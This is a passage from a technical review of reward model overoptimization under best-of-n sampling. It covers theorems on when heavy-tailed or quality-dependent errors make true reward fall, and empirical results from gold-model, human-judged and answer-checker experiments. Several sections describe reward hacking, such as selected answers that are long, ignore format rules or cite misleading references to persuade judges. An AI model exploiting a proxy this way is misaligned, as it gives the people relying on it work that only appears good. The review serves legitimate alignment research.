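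They also show that if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, then expected true reward never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of true reward. By the shape-transfer theorem, the expected true reward of best-of-n then never falls as n grows. Normal and Laplace errors both meet the concavity condition. For any smooth error density that fails it, there is a true reward with just two possible values for which expected true reward falls over some range as the score rises.

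A small share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to break the condition. Suppose a reward model's errors are normally distributed except on one answer in 10,000, where they are heavy-tailed. At n = 100, these rare answers can change the expected true reward by at most 1% of its range. But as n goes to infinity, nearly every winner is one of them, because only they receive the most extreme scores. The expected true reward then returns to the average for an unselected answer.

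When the error is independent of true reward, the winner's expected true reward is at least that of a single random sample at every n, however large the errors. This is because, for any given error, an answer with higher true reward gets a higher score and is therefore more likely to win. The winner's expected true reward can fall below that of a random sample only if the error depends on true reward.

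To help identify the type of tail, Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the fraction of wrong answers that score above each level. In the additive model, all wrong answers have the same true reward, so their scores differ only by the error. A curve that steepens without limit indicates normal-like tails, a straight line indicates exponential tails, and a curve that flattens out indicates heavy tails.

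The plot is informative only if the scores are on a scale where S = R + Z holds. Replacing every score s with e^s makes light tails look heavy but does not change which sample wins best-of-n.

### When true reward has no ceiling

A ceiling on true reward is natural when a checker marks each answer pass or fail. If true reward has no upper limit, the outcome also depends on how rare excellent answers are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how average true reward changes in this case when a rule keeps every answer scoring above a threshold t, and t rises.

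Their results also apply to best-of-n because, given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from all answers that score higher. Best-of-n is therefore threshold selection with the runner-up's score as the threshold. This threshold rises without limit as n grows, provided the scores have no upper bound.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It assumes that R and Z are independent and adds three conditions:

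- R has a finite average.
- Z is subexponential: for two independent errors, P(Z₁ + Z₂ > x) / P(Z > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In words, when two errors have a very large sum, it is nearly always because one of them is very large.
- R has a sufficiently lighter tail: for some p > 1, t^p · P(R > t) / P(Z > t) approaches 0.

Under these conditions E[R | S ≥ t] returns to E[R], so very strong selection does not improve expected true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Subexponential errors include lognormal errors and any whose tails follow a power law.

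The proof groups the answers that clear a high threshold t by their true reward R. Answers with a moderate R need an error Z of about t. The tail of Z is so flat there that an error above t − 3 is hardly more likely than one above t + 3, so true reward within this group has nearly its original distribution. The other groups contribute almost nothing in the limit. Very bad answers are rare and need even larger errors. Answers with a fairly large R and a fairly large error require two unlikely events at once. Answers so good that R alone almost reaches t are far rarer than errors of that size.

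Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. It again assumes independence, and it requires that P(Z > t+1) / P(Z > t) approach 0, so that each further unit of error becomes increasingly unlikely. If R has a finite average and no upper limit, E[R | S > t] then grows without limit. For any level c, an answer with R below c needs an error of more than t − c to clear the threshold, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for an answer with R above c + 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one, so the share of selected answers with R below c approaches 0. Since this holds for every c, E[R | S > t] has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues describe the theorem as generalizing a consequence of the identity of Gao and colleagues. It does not assume that R is normal.

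Laplace error satisfies neither theorem's condition, because its tail probability falls by the same factor with each further unit. If true reward R is normal and both R and the error Z have variance 1, the winner's average true reward levels off at √2 (about 1.41) as n grows. With normal error of the same variance, it passes that value before n = 30 and keeps rising, even though both reward models have the same correlation with true reward.

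### When true reward is heavy-tailed too

The third condition of Theorem 5 compares the tails of the error and the true reward R, so R can also be heavy-tailed. If the error follows a Student-t distribution with ν = 3 and R follows one with ν = 10, extreme errors are still far more common than extreme true rewards, and the winner's expected true reward returns to the average as n grows.

If true reward has the heavier tail by the same margin, one can exchange R and Z in the theorem, as Kwa and Thomas point out in the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). The expected error among the selected answers then returns to zero as n grows, and the entire gain in expected score comes from true reward. Something like this might apply to a search for rare breakthroughs, where the best candidates beat the rest by more than any judge's mistake.

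The case where R and Z have the same distribution lies between these. By symmetry, the average true reward at any score is then exactly half the score, whatever the tails, but the tails affect how individual winners reach that score. Under normal tails, a typical high scorer has a fair amount of both quality and error, because an extreme amount of either is disproportionately rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* illustrates that under heavy tails, a typical high score comes almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, with equal probability.

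Kwa and colleagues checked the theory by simulating best-of-n selection for n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each setting. They gave true reward a standard deviation of 2 and the error one of 1, so true reward accounted for 80% of the variance in scores. They drew true reward from either a normal distribution or a Student-t with ν = 10. With normal error, true reward rose steadily. In five of the six combinations with lognormal or Student-t error (ν = 3 or 5), it rose and then began to fall at an n of around 100 to 1,000.

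In the sixth combination, error had ν = 5 and true reward had ν = 10, so their tails were the closest in weight. The paper puts the peak in true reward at around n = 100,000, which is beyond the simulation's stated range, so the theorem is better evidence for the later decline than the data. The paper also tests Lévy-distributed error, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. With this error, selection never raised true reward noticeably above its starting point.

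### Simulated maps of when true reward turns down

Gui and colleagues ran a more systematic set of simulations, with n up to 512. They combined three distributions of true reward, six correlations between score and true reward (from 0.5 to 0.95) and nine kinds of error, for 162 cells in total. The error is independent of true reward in 144 cells, and its size depends on true reward in the other 18. For each cell they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates and recorded a downturn only if true reward at n = 512 was below its earlier peak by more than chance could explain.

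Their main map uses a true reward spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The results for independent error follow.

| Error | Result up to n = 512 |
|---|---|
| Normal | True reward rises throughout |
| Laplace | No downturn; mostly a plateau |
| Student-t, ν = 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 | Downturn at all six correlations |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | Borderline |
| Student-t, ν = 30 | True reward rises throughout |

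A better reward model delays the downturn and makes it smaller. With ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moves the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and shrinks the subsequent loss from 0.50 to 0.30. With ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the peak comes at n = 128 and the loss by n = 512 is only 0.02. Overall accuracy therefore helps predict when the downturn starts, but even a correlation of 0.95 doesn't rule one out.

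The distribution of true reward also matters within this range of n. Each distribution had 54 cells, including those with dependent error. A downturn appeared in 24 cells when true reward was evenly spread, 28 when it was either right or wrong, and 17 when it was normal. A normal true reward has no ceiling, so selection can keep finding better answers for longer. By Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues, the winner's true reward must still eventually return to the average in all the Student-t cells with normal true reward.

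The row for ν = 30 looks exactly like the row for normal error, although its tails are heavy and its true reward must eventually return to the average. The return is too slow to see in the simulation. By the rough rule for the peak, true reward starts to fall only at around n = 300,000, which is hundreds of times the largest n simulated. Past the peak, the excess over the average shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512 this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30, and for ν = 30 it doesn't fall to 0.08 until n exceeds 10³².

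Error with ν = 30 is as harmless as normal error if n never exceeds 512. But a curve that rises up to n = 512 is not reliable evidence about n = 1,000,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no best-of-n curve measured up to a finite n can rule out a later return to the average.

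## Measured gaps between proxy and true reward as n grows

Researchers can specify a reward model's errors in a simulation, but they have to measure those of a trained reward model, and what they can measure depends on what they use in place of true reward. A gold reward model gives scores that can be put on the same scale as the proxy's, so researchers can measure the gap between proxy and true reward directly. Preference rates from human judges and pass rates from answer checkers show whether true reward rises or falls with n, but they show the size of the gap only indirectly or not at all.

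### Gold reward model: the fitted law

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment. Their reference policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of following written instructions. In each pair of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold-model score as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of these labels and used another 10,000 for validation.

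The gap between proxy and gold scores is meaningful only if both are on the same scale. The gold labels record which answer is better but not by how much, so a proxy trained on them comes out on the wrong scale. Gao and colleagues corrected this after the experiments. They shifted every reward model's scores so that the reference policy's answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They then rescaled each proxy's scores so that score differences best predicted the preference probabilities implied by the gold scores. These adjustments don't change which answer best-of-n selects.

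As n grew, the winner's gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the curve

R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

fits the results well. R is the gain in gold score over an unselected answer, and α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The first term, α·d, is the straight line in √KL that normally distributed, independent error would produce. The second term, −β·d², is what bends the curve down.

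Setting the derivative α − 2β·d to zero gives the peak:

d = α/(2β), KL = α²/(4β²), R = α²/(4β).

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so the best n is about e^(1 + α²/(4β²)). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats and n = 147.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
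| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

On this curve, the gain stays within 10% of its peak from n = 17 to about n = 2,800, so an experiment that stops at a few hundred answers would probably show a plateau. The gain reaches half its peak by n = 3 and doesn't fall back to half until about n = 314,000.

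The best n is also very sensitive to β, because it grows exponentially with the square of α/β. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from n = 147 to about 1,400. Lowering it to 0.125 moves the peak to about 24 million, far beyond any realistic experiment. A moderate improvement in a reward model can therefore push the decline past the largest n tested without removing it.

Gao and colleagues found the formula by trying various functional forms, which would normally make it suspect. But they chose the best-of-n form when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). They call this a true advance prediction and report that the formula fits well. The test is demanding because a form that merely levels off after its peak could match the first 6 nats and miss the rest. They also saw visually similar results in WebGPT's web-browsing setting.

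The law describes true reward, not the gap. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory comparable formula for the proxy score. Their fits to the proxy score at low KL consistently underestimated it at higher KL, so a forecast of the gap based on those fits would have been too small.

The law also cannot hold for every n. Under it, the gain returns to zero at d = α/β (about 24 million answers in the example) and then falls without limit, but any bounded measure of quality has a floor. If the gain did fall below zero, independent error could not be the whole explanation, because the answer selected under independent error is never worse on average than a random one. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart.

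### Proxy size, data and policy size

With the amount of data fixed, both constants changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The trends were regular enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely more accurate than chance and did not follow the trend.

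More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but no clean formula related α and β to the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance on the validation pairs, and selecting with them gained little. Gao and colleagues tested whether the small datasets simply gave the model too few training steps. Going through the same data four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, while going once through four times as much data improved it substantially.

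"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also hypothesizes that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to best-of-n selection, regardless of their size or amount of training data. This would be convenient because validation loss is easy to measure. The paper describes its comparison at n = 1,000 as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

The size of the reference policy mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy produced better answers before selection and gained less from it than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy did. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the proxy–true gap was almost the same too, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's errors any faster in this experiment. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

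### How the amount of preference data caps the gain

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M, a relationship for which the earlier experiment gave no formula. The paper starts from a simplified model with a large universe of possible answers, each with an independent, normally distributed true reward of standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers relevant.

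M comparisons can mention at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even a perfect reading of the data can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal values, or fall back on an average answer. Call the gain from that choice G. For any t > 0,

e^(t·E[G]) ≤ E[e^(tG)] ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).

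The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the exponential of the largest value by the sum over all the candidates. Taking logarithms and dividing by t leaves E[G] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t gives σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). This has the same shape as the ceiling σ·√(2·KL) from information theory, with the logarithm of the data in place of the KL divergence. Since both ceilings apply,

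gain ≤ σ·√( 2·min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

To show that a gain of this order is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons on a set of about √(2M) answers, comparing every pair once. This ranks the whole set, so selection can find the best of the roughly p·√(2M) answers relevant to the prompt. The gain from this procedure and the upper bound both grow as √(log M). Because log √M is half of log M, the gain is smaller than the bound by a factor of at most about √2 for large M. Noisy labels don't change the growth rate, because ranking each answer by its share of wins averages out the noise.

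Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling from the data is 3.26, and best-of-n reaches the matching KL divergence at n of about 550. With a million comparisons, the ceiling is 4.45, and the matching n is about 54,000. A hundred times as much data allows n to be about a hundred times as large but raises the ceiling by only 37%.

The theorem explains why limited data limit useful selection, but it does not predict a decline in true reward. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data, so selecting harder on that proxy never lowers expected true reward. A trained reward model offers no such guarantee, because it can give a very high score to an answer unlike anything in its training data. The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent, so it represents generalization, the reason for training a reward model, only crudely through the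 fraction p.

Aouad and colleagues tested the growth rate with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. The reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 comparisons, or 300 per prompt. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For evaluation, the policy generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded each proxy's peak, the highest average gold score at any n they evaluated up to 8,192.

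They then fitted four two-parameter curves to the peaks of ten 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. R² is the share of the variation a curve accounts for.

| Peak gain assumed linear in | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it barely distinguishes log M from √(log M). Between M = 600 and M = 300,000, a graph of √(log M) against log M departs from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise, so data that fit one will nearly fit the other. For the smallest proxy, the paired test found no significant difference between them. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, log M fit slightly better for that proxy (0.954 against 0.951). For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies, √(log M) fits better, and with noiseless labels the difference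 is statistically significant for both.

The choice between √(log M) and log M matters little in practice, because returns to more comparisons diminish quickly under both. If both curves pass through the same two endpoints, multiplying the data by another hundred would add 59% of the rise already seen if √(log M) holds, and 74% if log M holds.

The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The number of training updates also grew with M, from one for the smallest dataset to 500 for the largest, because each update used 600 comparisons. The repeated-data check by Gao and colleagues suggests that extra updates alone do little, but it concerned other models, and none of their runs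 was as short as a single update.

The gold scores did not match the model's assumption of normality either. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail on the low side. The law still fits well even though its assumptions hold only roughly, which counts somewhat in its favor.

### Human judges

The human-judged results most relevant to best-of-n are from 2020 and 2021. Stiennon and colleagues compared selecting summaries with their learned reward models to selecting them with ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. People judged the selected summaries at increasing n. Quality peaked at a smaller n and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of the learned reward models.

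ROUGE was a weak proxy, and it became less accurate as the summaries improved. It matched human labelers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models that had only imitated human writing. For summaries from models trained with human feedback, this fell to about 50%, which is chance. The learned reward models still matched labelers' preferences in 62% of these harder comparisons. A proxy's accuracy on ordinary answers can therefore overstate its accuracy on the better answers that remain after selection.

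In the WebGPT experiments of Nakano and colleagues, the 68% preference for best-of-64 answers corresponds to a difference of 0.75 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. Comparing this with the difference in reward-model scores gives an estimate of the gap between proxy and true reward.

The human comparisons stopped at n = 64. The reward model's training data came mainly from the imitation policy and earlier rounds of best-of-n, and Nakano and colleagues suggest that this may have made it more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning. When a reward model has been trained on many answers selected in earlier rounds, the answers it ranks highest are less likely to be unlike its training data.

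The judges are also an imperfect standard. They assess the factual accuracy of WebGPT's answers using the web pages the answers cite. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards choosing references that labelers find convincing, even when they don't represent the evidence fairly. Selection that exploits this weakness would appear in the results as an improvement.

Cost is also why human-judged curves have so few points. Distinguishing a 68% preference rate from a 66% rate with reasonable confidence takes more than 4,000 judgments at each n. Using human judges to establish a decline as gentle as the one in the worked example would be very expensive.

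### Answer checkers: a survey of 65 cases

A checker makes it easy to test many reward models on the same answers. Gui and colleagues made the widest such comparison by reanalyzing the public answer pools of the PPE benchmark (Preference Proxy Evaluations, 2024). Four language models, among them Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, supplied 32 answers to each of about 510 prompts in each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, short Python programs, and instructions with checkable constraints. Thirteen learned reward models scored all the answers, which gives 65 pairs of task and reward model.

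For each pair, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 with that of all 32. In 59 of the 65 pairs, the top four were at least as accurate as the full set. All six exceptions came from MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four minus average (points) | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 (points) |
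|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

For the last four reward models the best n is 1, so any selection makes the programs worse. These models rank a wrong program above a right one more often than not. This is ordinary inaccuracy, and calling it overoptimization would be misleading because overoptimization requires true reward to rise first. Only Eurus-7B shows a rise followed by a fall that Gui and colleagues could distinguish from chance. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.8 to 10 points. The curve for Skywork-Llama-8B has the same shape but did not pass their test.

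By this strict standard, overoptimization appeared in one of 65 cases. Harmful selection in the wider sense appeared in up to six, close to half of the thirteen reward models tested on code. These six stay negative regardless of how ties in the scores are broken. If the top two answers are used instead of the top four, one case from graduate-level science is also negative. If the top eight are used, Eurus-7B moves just above zero.

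As a check, Gui and colleagues included a deliberately crude scorer based on verbosity, and the top four answers it picked from the pools were worse than average on all five tasks. The method can therefore detect large effects, so insensitivity to them doesn't explain the low count for the learned reward models. The wide interval for Eurus-7B suggests that the method could easily have missed declines of less than about four points.

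The failures also depend on which language model wrote the programs. The top four answers by Eurus-7B's scores were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. Selecting with any of the other five reward models in the table also raises accuracy for some of the four language models and lowers it for others. A safe n therefore depends on the language model as well as the reward model.

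The survey only goes up to n = 32, so it provides little evidence about the top 1% of scores. Its language models and reward models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the one-in-65 figure may not hold for current ones.

### Longer searches on mathematics

Gui and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling on two sets of mathematics problems, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K and the harder competition problems of MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem, and four reward models scored them. With questions and answers presented in the normal way, accuracy peaked before n = 256 in seven of the eight combinations of problem set and reward model, but had fallen by at most 0.7 points by n = 256. They could not distinguish a decline from chance in any of the eight, so as far as the data can show, accuracy levelled off.

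Changing the input was enough to produce a real decline in accuracy. When a reward model called Tulu-3 8B received only the answer, formatted as a user's message, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 points at n = 256. With the normal chat format and a placeholder in place of the question, the decline was only 0.8 points, within the range of chance. The unusual format therefore seems to have caused much of the larger decline. This suggests that reward models may be unreliable on text in a layout they were not trained on.

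*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports much larger declines, in experiments with n up to 512. The answers were generated by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected using OASST, an openly available reward model.

| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

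The GSM8K result is the best documented of the three. The decline is several times the reported margins of error, and two other reward models from the Skywork family produced the same rise and fall on that benchmark. One of them, built on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, is also among the four that Gui and colleagues tested on GSM8K. In their test, its accuracy peaked at n = 12 and was 0.7 points lower at n = 256, a statistically insignificant drop. The studies differ in the language model that wrote the answers, the instructions it received and the largest n, and any of these could explain why only one study found a clear decline with this reward model.

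The 1.7% accuracy on BigBench-Hard should be interpreted with caution. Many of the benchmark's tasks are multiple-choice, so even random guessing should score well above that. An accuracy this low suggests that many winning answers failed because the checker found no answer in the required form, not because the reasoning was wrong. Yu and colleagues give a similar example from GSM8K, in which the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and also lacked the required final line. Ignoring format instructions is a fault, but a less alarming one than a preference for bad reasoning, and a pass rate doesn't distinguish between them.

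These results cannot be pooled into a single rate of decline, because Yu and colleagues chose OASST partly as a strong baseline for demonstrating reward hacking, while the PPE pools existed before anyone looked for declines in them. The survey is therefore more useful for estimating how often declines occur at small n, and the experiments designed to provoke them for estimating how severe they can become at large n.

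The n at which a decline begins varies just as widely. Accuracy on Python programs fell from n = 2 onward with Eurus-7B and from the first selection with four other reward models, yet several reward models showed no measurable loss on mathematics after 256 draws. In Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments, changing the size of the proxy was enough to shift the peak.

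## Random noise or systematic bias: what makes true reward fall

True reward fell with n in some of these experiments and levelled off or kept rising in others. The results for independent error narrow down what can cause a fall:

1. If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, stronger selection widens the proxy–true gap but does not lower expected true reward.
2. In some experiments, expected true reward fell as n grew.
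3. In those experiments, then, the errors are either heavy-tailed or dependent on true reward.

Heavy-tailed error that is independent of true reward can at worst bring best-of-n back to the quality of a random answer. Error that depends on true reward can push it lower, but may be easier to correct, because the overrated answers may share a feature that a reward model could learn to recognize.

### How far the argument holds

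Light tails do not guarantee that true reward never falls. The proof by Gui and colleagues requires the stronger condition that the logarithm of the error's density is concave. Suppose that, whatever the quality of the answer, 99% of errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% are normal with a standard deviation of 10. If half the answers are correct (R = 1) and half wrong (R = 0), the odds that an answer is correct are 11 to 1 at a score of 3 but only 1.06 to 1 at a score of 6, because nearly every answer that scores 6 has an error from the wider distribution. The odds rise again at higher scores, as they must under light tails, but they don't reach 2.7 to 1 until a score of about 100, which no realistic amount of sampling would produce. At any practical n, a small share of unusually large errors therefore has the same effect as heavy tails.

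The argument still holds when true reward is averaged over prompts. The average can fall only if selection lowers true reward on at least one prompt, and the conditions must fail on any such prompt.

Error that is independent of quality cannot make the top 1% of answers by score, or any other top fraction, worse on average than the whole pool. In the survey of Python programs by Gui and colleagues, three reward models (Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B) selected programs that were worse than random ones by more than chance could explain, so their errors must depend on quality. Where true reward peaks and then falls but stays above the level of a random answer, either independent error or systematic bias could be the cause.

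### What the gold-model law can show about cause

In the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gain in true reward followed d(α − β·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The proxy score was roughly a straight line in d. If its slope is p, then

gap = p·d − d(α − β·d) = (p − α)·d + β·d².

Gao and colleagues interpret the linear part of the gap as regressional Goodhart, because independent normal noise would make both curves straight lines with different slopes. They expect the β term to come mostly from extremal Goodhart. With the invented values p = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gap divides as follows.

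| n | d | Gap | Linear part | β part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

On this interpretation, most of the gap comes from noise at small n and from the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers at large n. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, which fits this interpretation, since larger reward models might well score unfamiliar answers more accurately. Gao and colleagues had also seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, in other experiments with the same kind of prompts.

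However, the attribution is based on the shape of the curve rather than on examining the errors, and heavy-tailed independent noise would also bend the curve down.

The cause of the linear part of the gap is also ambiguous. Gao and colleagues use a preference for long answers as an example of both the extremal and causal types, and they expect the causal type to look regressional in the measurements. The same preference could therefore contribute to both parts of the gap. The constants α and β describe how the gap grows with d, but we can't determine its cause from them.

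### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked directly for heavy tails in two open reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark. The models were an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters, built on the language model Pythia, and Starling 7B-alpha, with seven billion parameters.

| Scored text | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Pythia 1.4B | Roughly normal |
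| 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Starling 7B | Ambiguous; heavier than normal |
| 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, written by Llama 7B-chat | Starling 7B | Roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side |

Kwa and colleagues used several plots to judge the tails, including one of the Hill estimator, which estimates the power in a power-law tail from the logarithms of the largest values. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate should stabilize as the number of values included varies. It never stabilized on the Llama texts. On random tokens, it stayed near 0.20 among the highest scores, which would correspond to a Student-t distribution with ν = 5, but it fluctuated lower down, and an outlier affected another of the plots. They give the Llama result more weight because a language model is a more realistic reference policy than a generator of random tokens.

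Random samples contain few extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. The best sequence it found scored about 2.24, which is not very high, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The sequence is even less of a concern for best-of-n, which would need around e^1,340 samples to draw it.

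These measurements concern the tails of the score, while the argument is about the tails of the error. Kwa and colleagues consider light-tailed scores a strong indication of light-tailed error. When the error Z is independent of true reward R, one can say more than that. For any level m,

P(S > t) ≥ P(R > m) · P(Z > t − m),

because an answer whose true reward exceeds m and whose error exceeds t − m must score above t. If very large errors were common, very large scores would be too. Heavy-tailed error can hide behind light-tailed scores only if error and true reward offset each other, and then they are not independent.

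The evidence is limited. It covers two reward models, and the Llama texts began with five random tokens instead of a real prompt. A sample of 16,000 would contain only one or two cases of a fault that affects one answer in 10,000. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that stronger search might uncover heavy tails, or that the reward models in the gold-model experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors while open reward models do not.

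*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously to select answers according to a Hill estimate of the reward tail. But the shape of the tail gives little information about which answers are in it. Gui and colleagues tested how well three measurements could predict where a limit on n, chosen on half of the data, would raise accuracy on the other half. They report the probability that a measurement ranks a case where the limit helped above one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The spread of the top scores had a result of 0.36, with an interval that included 0.5. The accuracy of the top-scoring answers reached 0.98, and plain pairwise accuracy 0.97.

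### Noise that is larger on bad answers

Kwa and colleagues conclude that dependence between error and true reward probably explains the declines in the gold-model experiments. One form of dependence is a bias, such as extra points for a bad habit. Errors that average zero at every level of quality can also lower true reward if they are larger on bad answers than on good ones.

Suppose half the answers are correct (R = 1) and half are wrong (R = 0). The reward model's score is R plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. At a score of 2, the odds are 2.2 to 1 that an answer is correct. At a score of 4, the odds are 1.7 to 1 that it is wrong, and at 6 they are 60 to 1 that it is wrong. The model scores a correct answer above a wrong one 71% of the time. Best-of-2 raises the chance of returning a correct answer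 from 50% to 61%, but best-of-1,000 lowers it to about 21%.

The density of the normal distribution shows why. For an answer with true reward r and an error of standard deviation σ(r), the log density of a score s is, up to a constant,

−s²/(2σ²) + s·r/σ² − r²/(2σ²) − log σ.

At high scores the s² term dominates, and it depends on quality only through σ, so the highest scores come from the quality level with the largest σ. True reward itself first appears in the s·r term, which decides the outcome only when σ is the same at every level. Gui and colleagues state in a proposition that if true reward is bounded and σ(r) is continuous with a single maximum, the winner's expected true reward approaches the quality level where σ peaks as n grows. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than picking an answer at random.

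They simulated the effect with true reward spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. In six settings, the error was about seven times as large on the worst answers as on the best, and in six others it was about seven times as large on the best. When the best answers had the largest errors, true reward was highest at n = 512, the largest n they tried. When the worst answers had them, true reward peaked earlier and then fell in four of the six settings. Raising the correlation between score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.8 moved the peak from n = 4 to n = 32 and reduced the drop after the peak from 1.94 to 0.60. Since true reward cannot exceed 1.73, a drop of 1.94 left the selected answer below zero, the average for a random answer. At a correlation of 0.8, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, true reward did not fall by n = 512.

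No downturn appeared in cells where the size of the error was proportional to how far true reward was from the average, whether above or below. The best and worst answers in those cells have equally large errors, so the s·r term makes the best answers score higher.

Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in which true reward has no ceiling. True reward is standard normal, answers with true reward between −1 and 1 receive normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers receive none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all very high scores go to middling answers. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of expected true reward at 0, though by the reasoning above it should be 1, the upper edge of the noisy band. Either limit is finite, whereas independent error of this kind would allow expected true reward to grow without limit.

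It is less clear why real reward models would make larger or more favorable errors on bad answers. One suggestion is that quality and error compete for limited resources. In an answer of fixed length, for example, words that only raise the reward model's score leave less room for content. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used toy environments to study proxies that leave out part of what matters, and Gao and colleagues note that the resulting curves look very similar to the gold-model curves.

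### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

For tasks with right and wrong answers, we can observe the scores of correct and wrong answers separately. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one draw to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Accuracy at very large n depends on which group's scores have the heavier upper tail. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, there are four cases.

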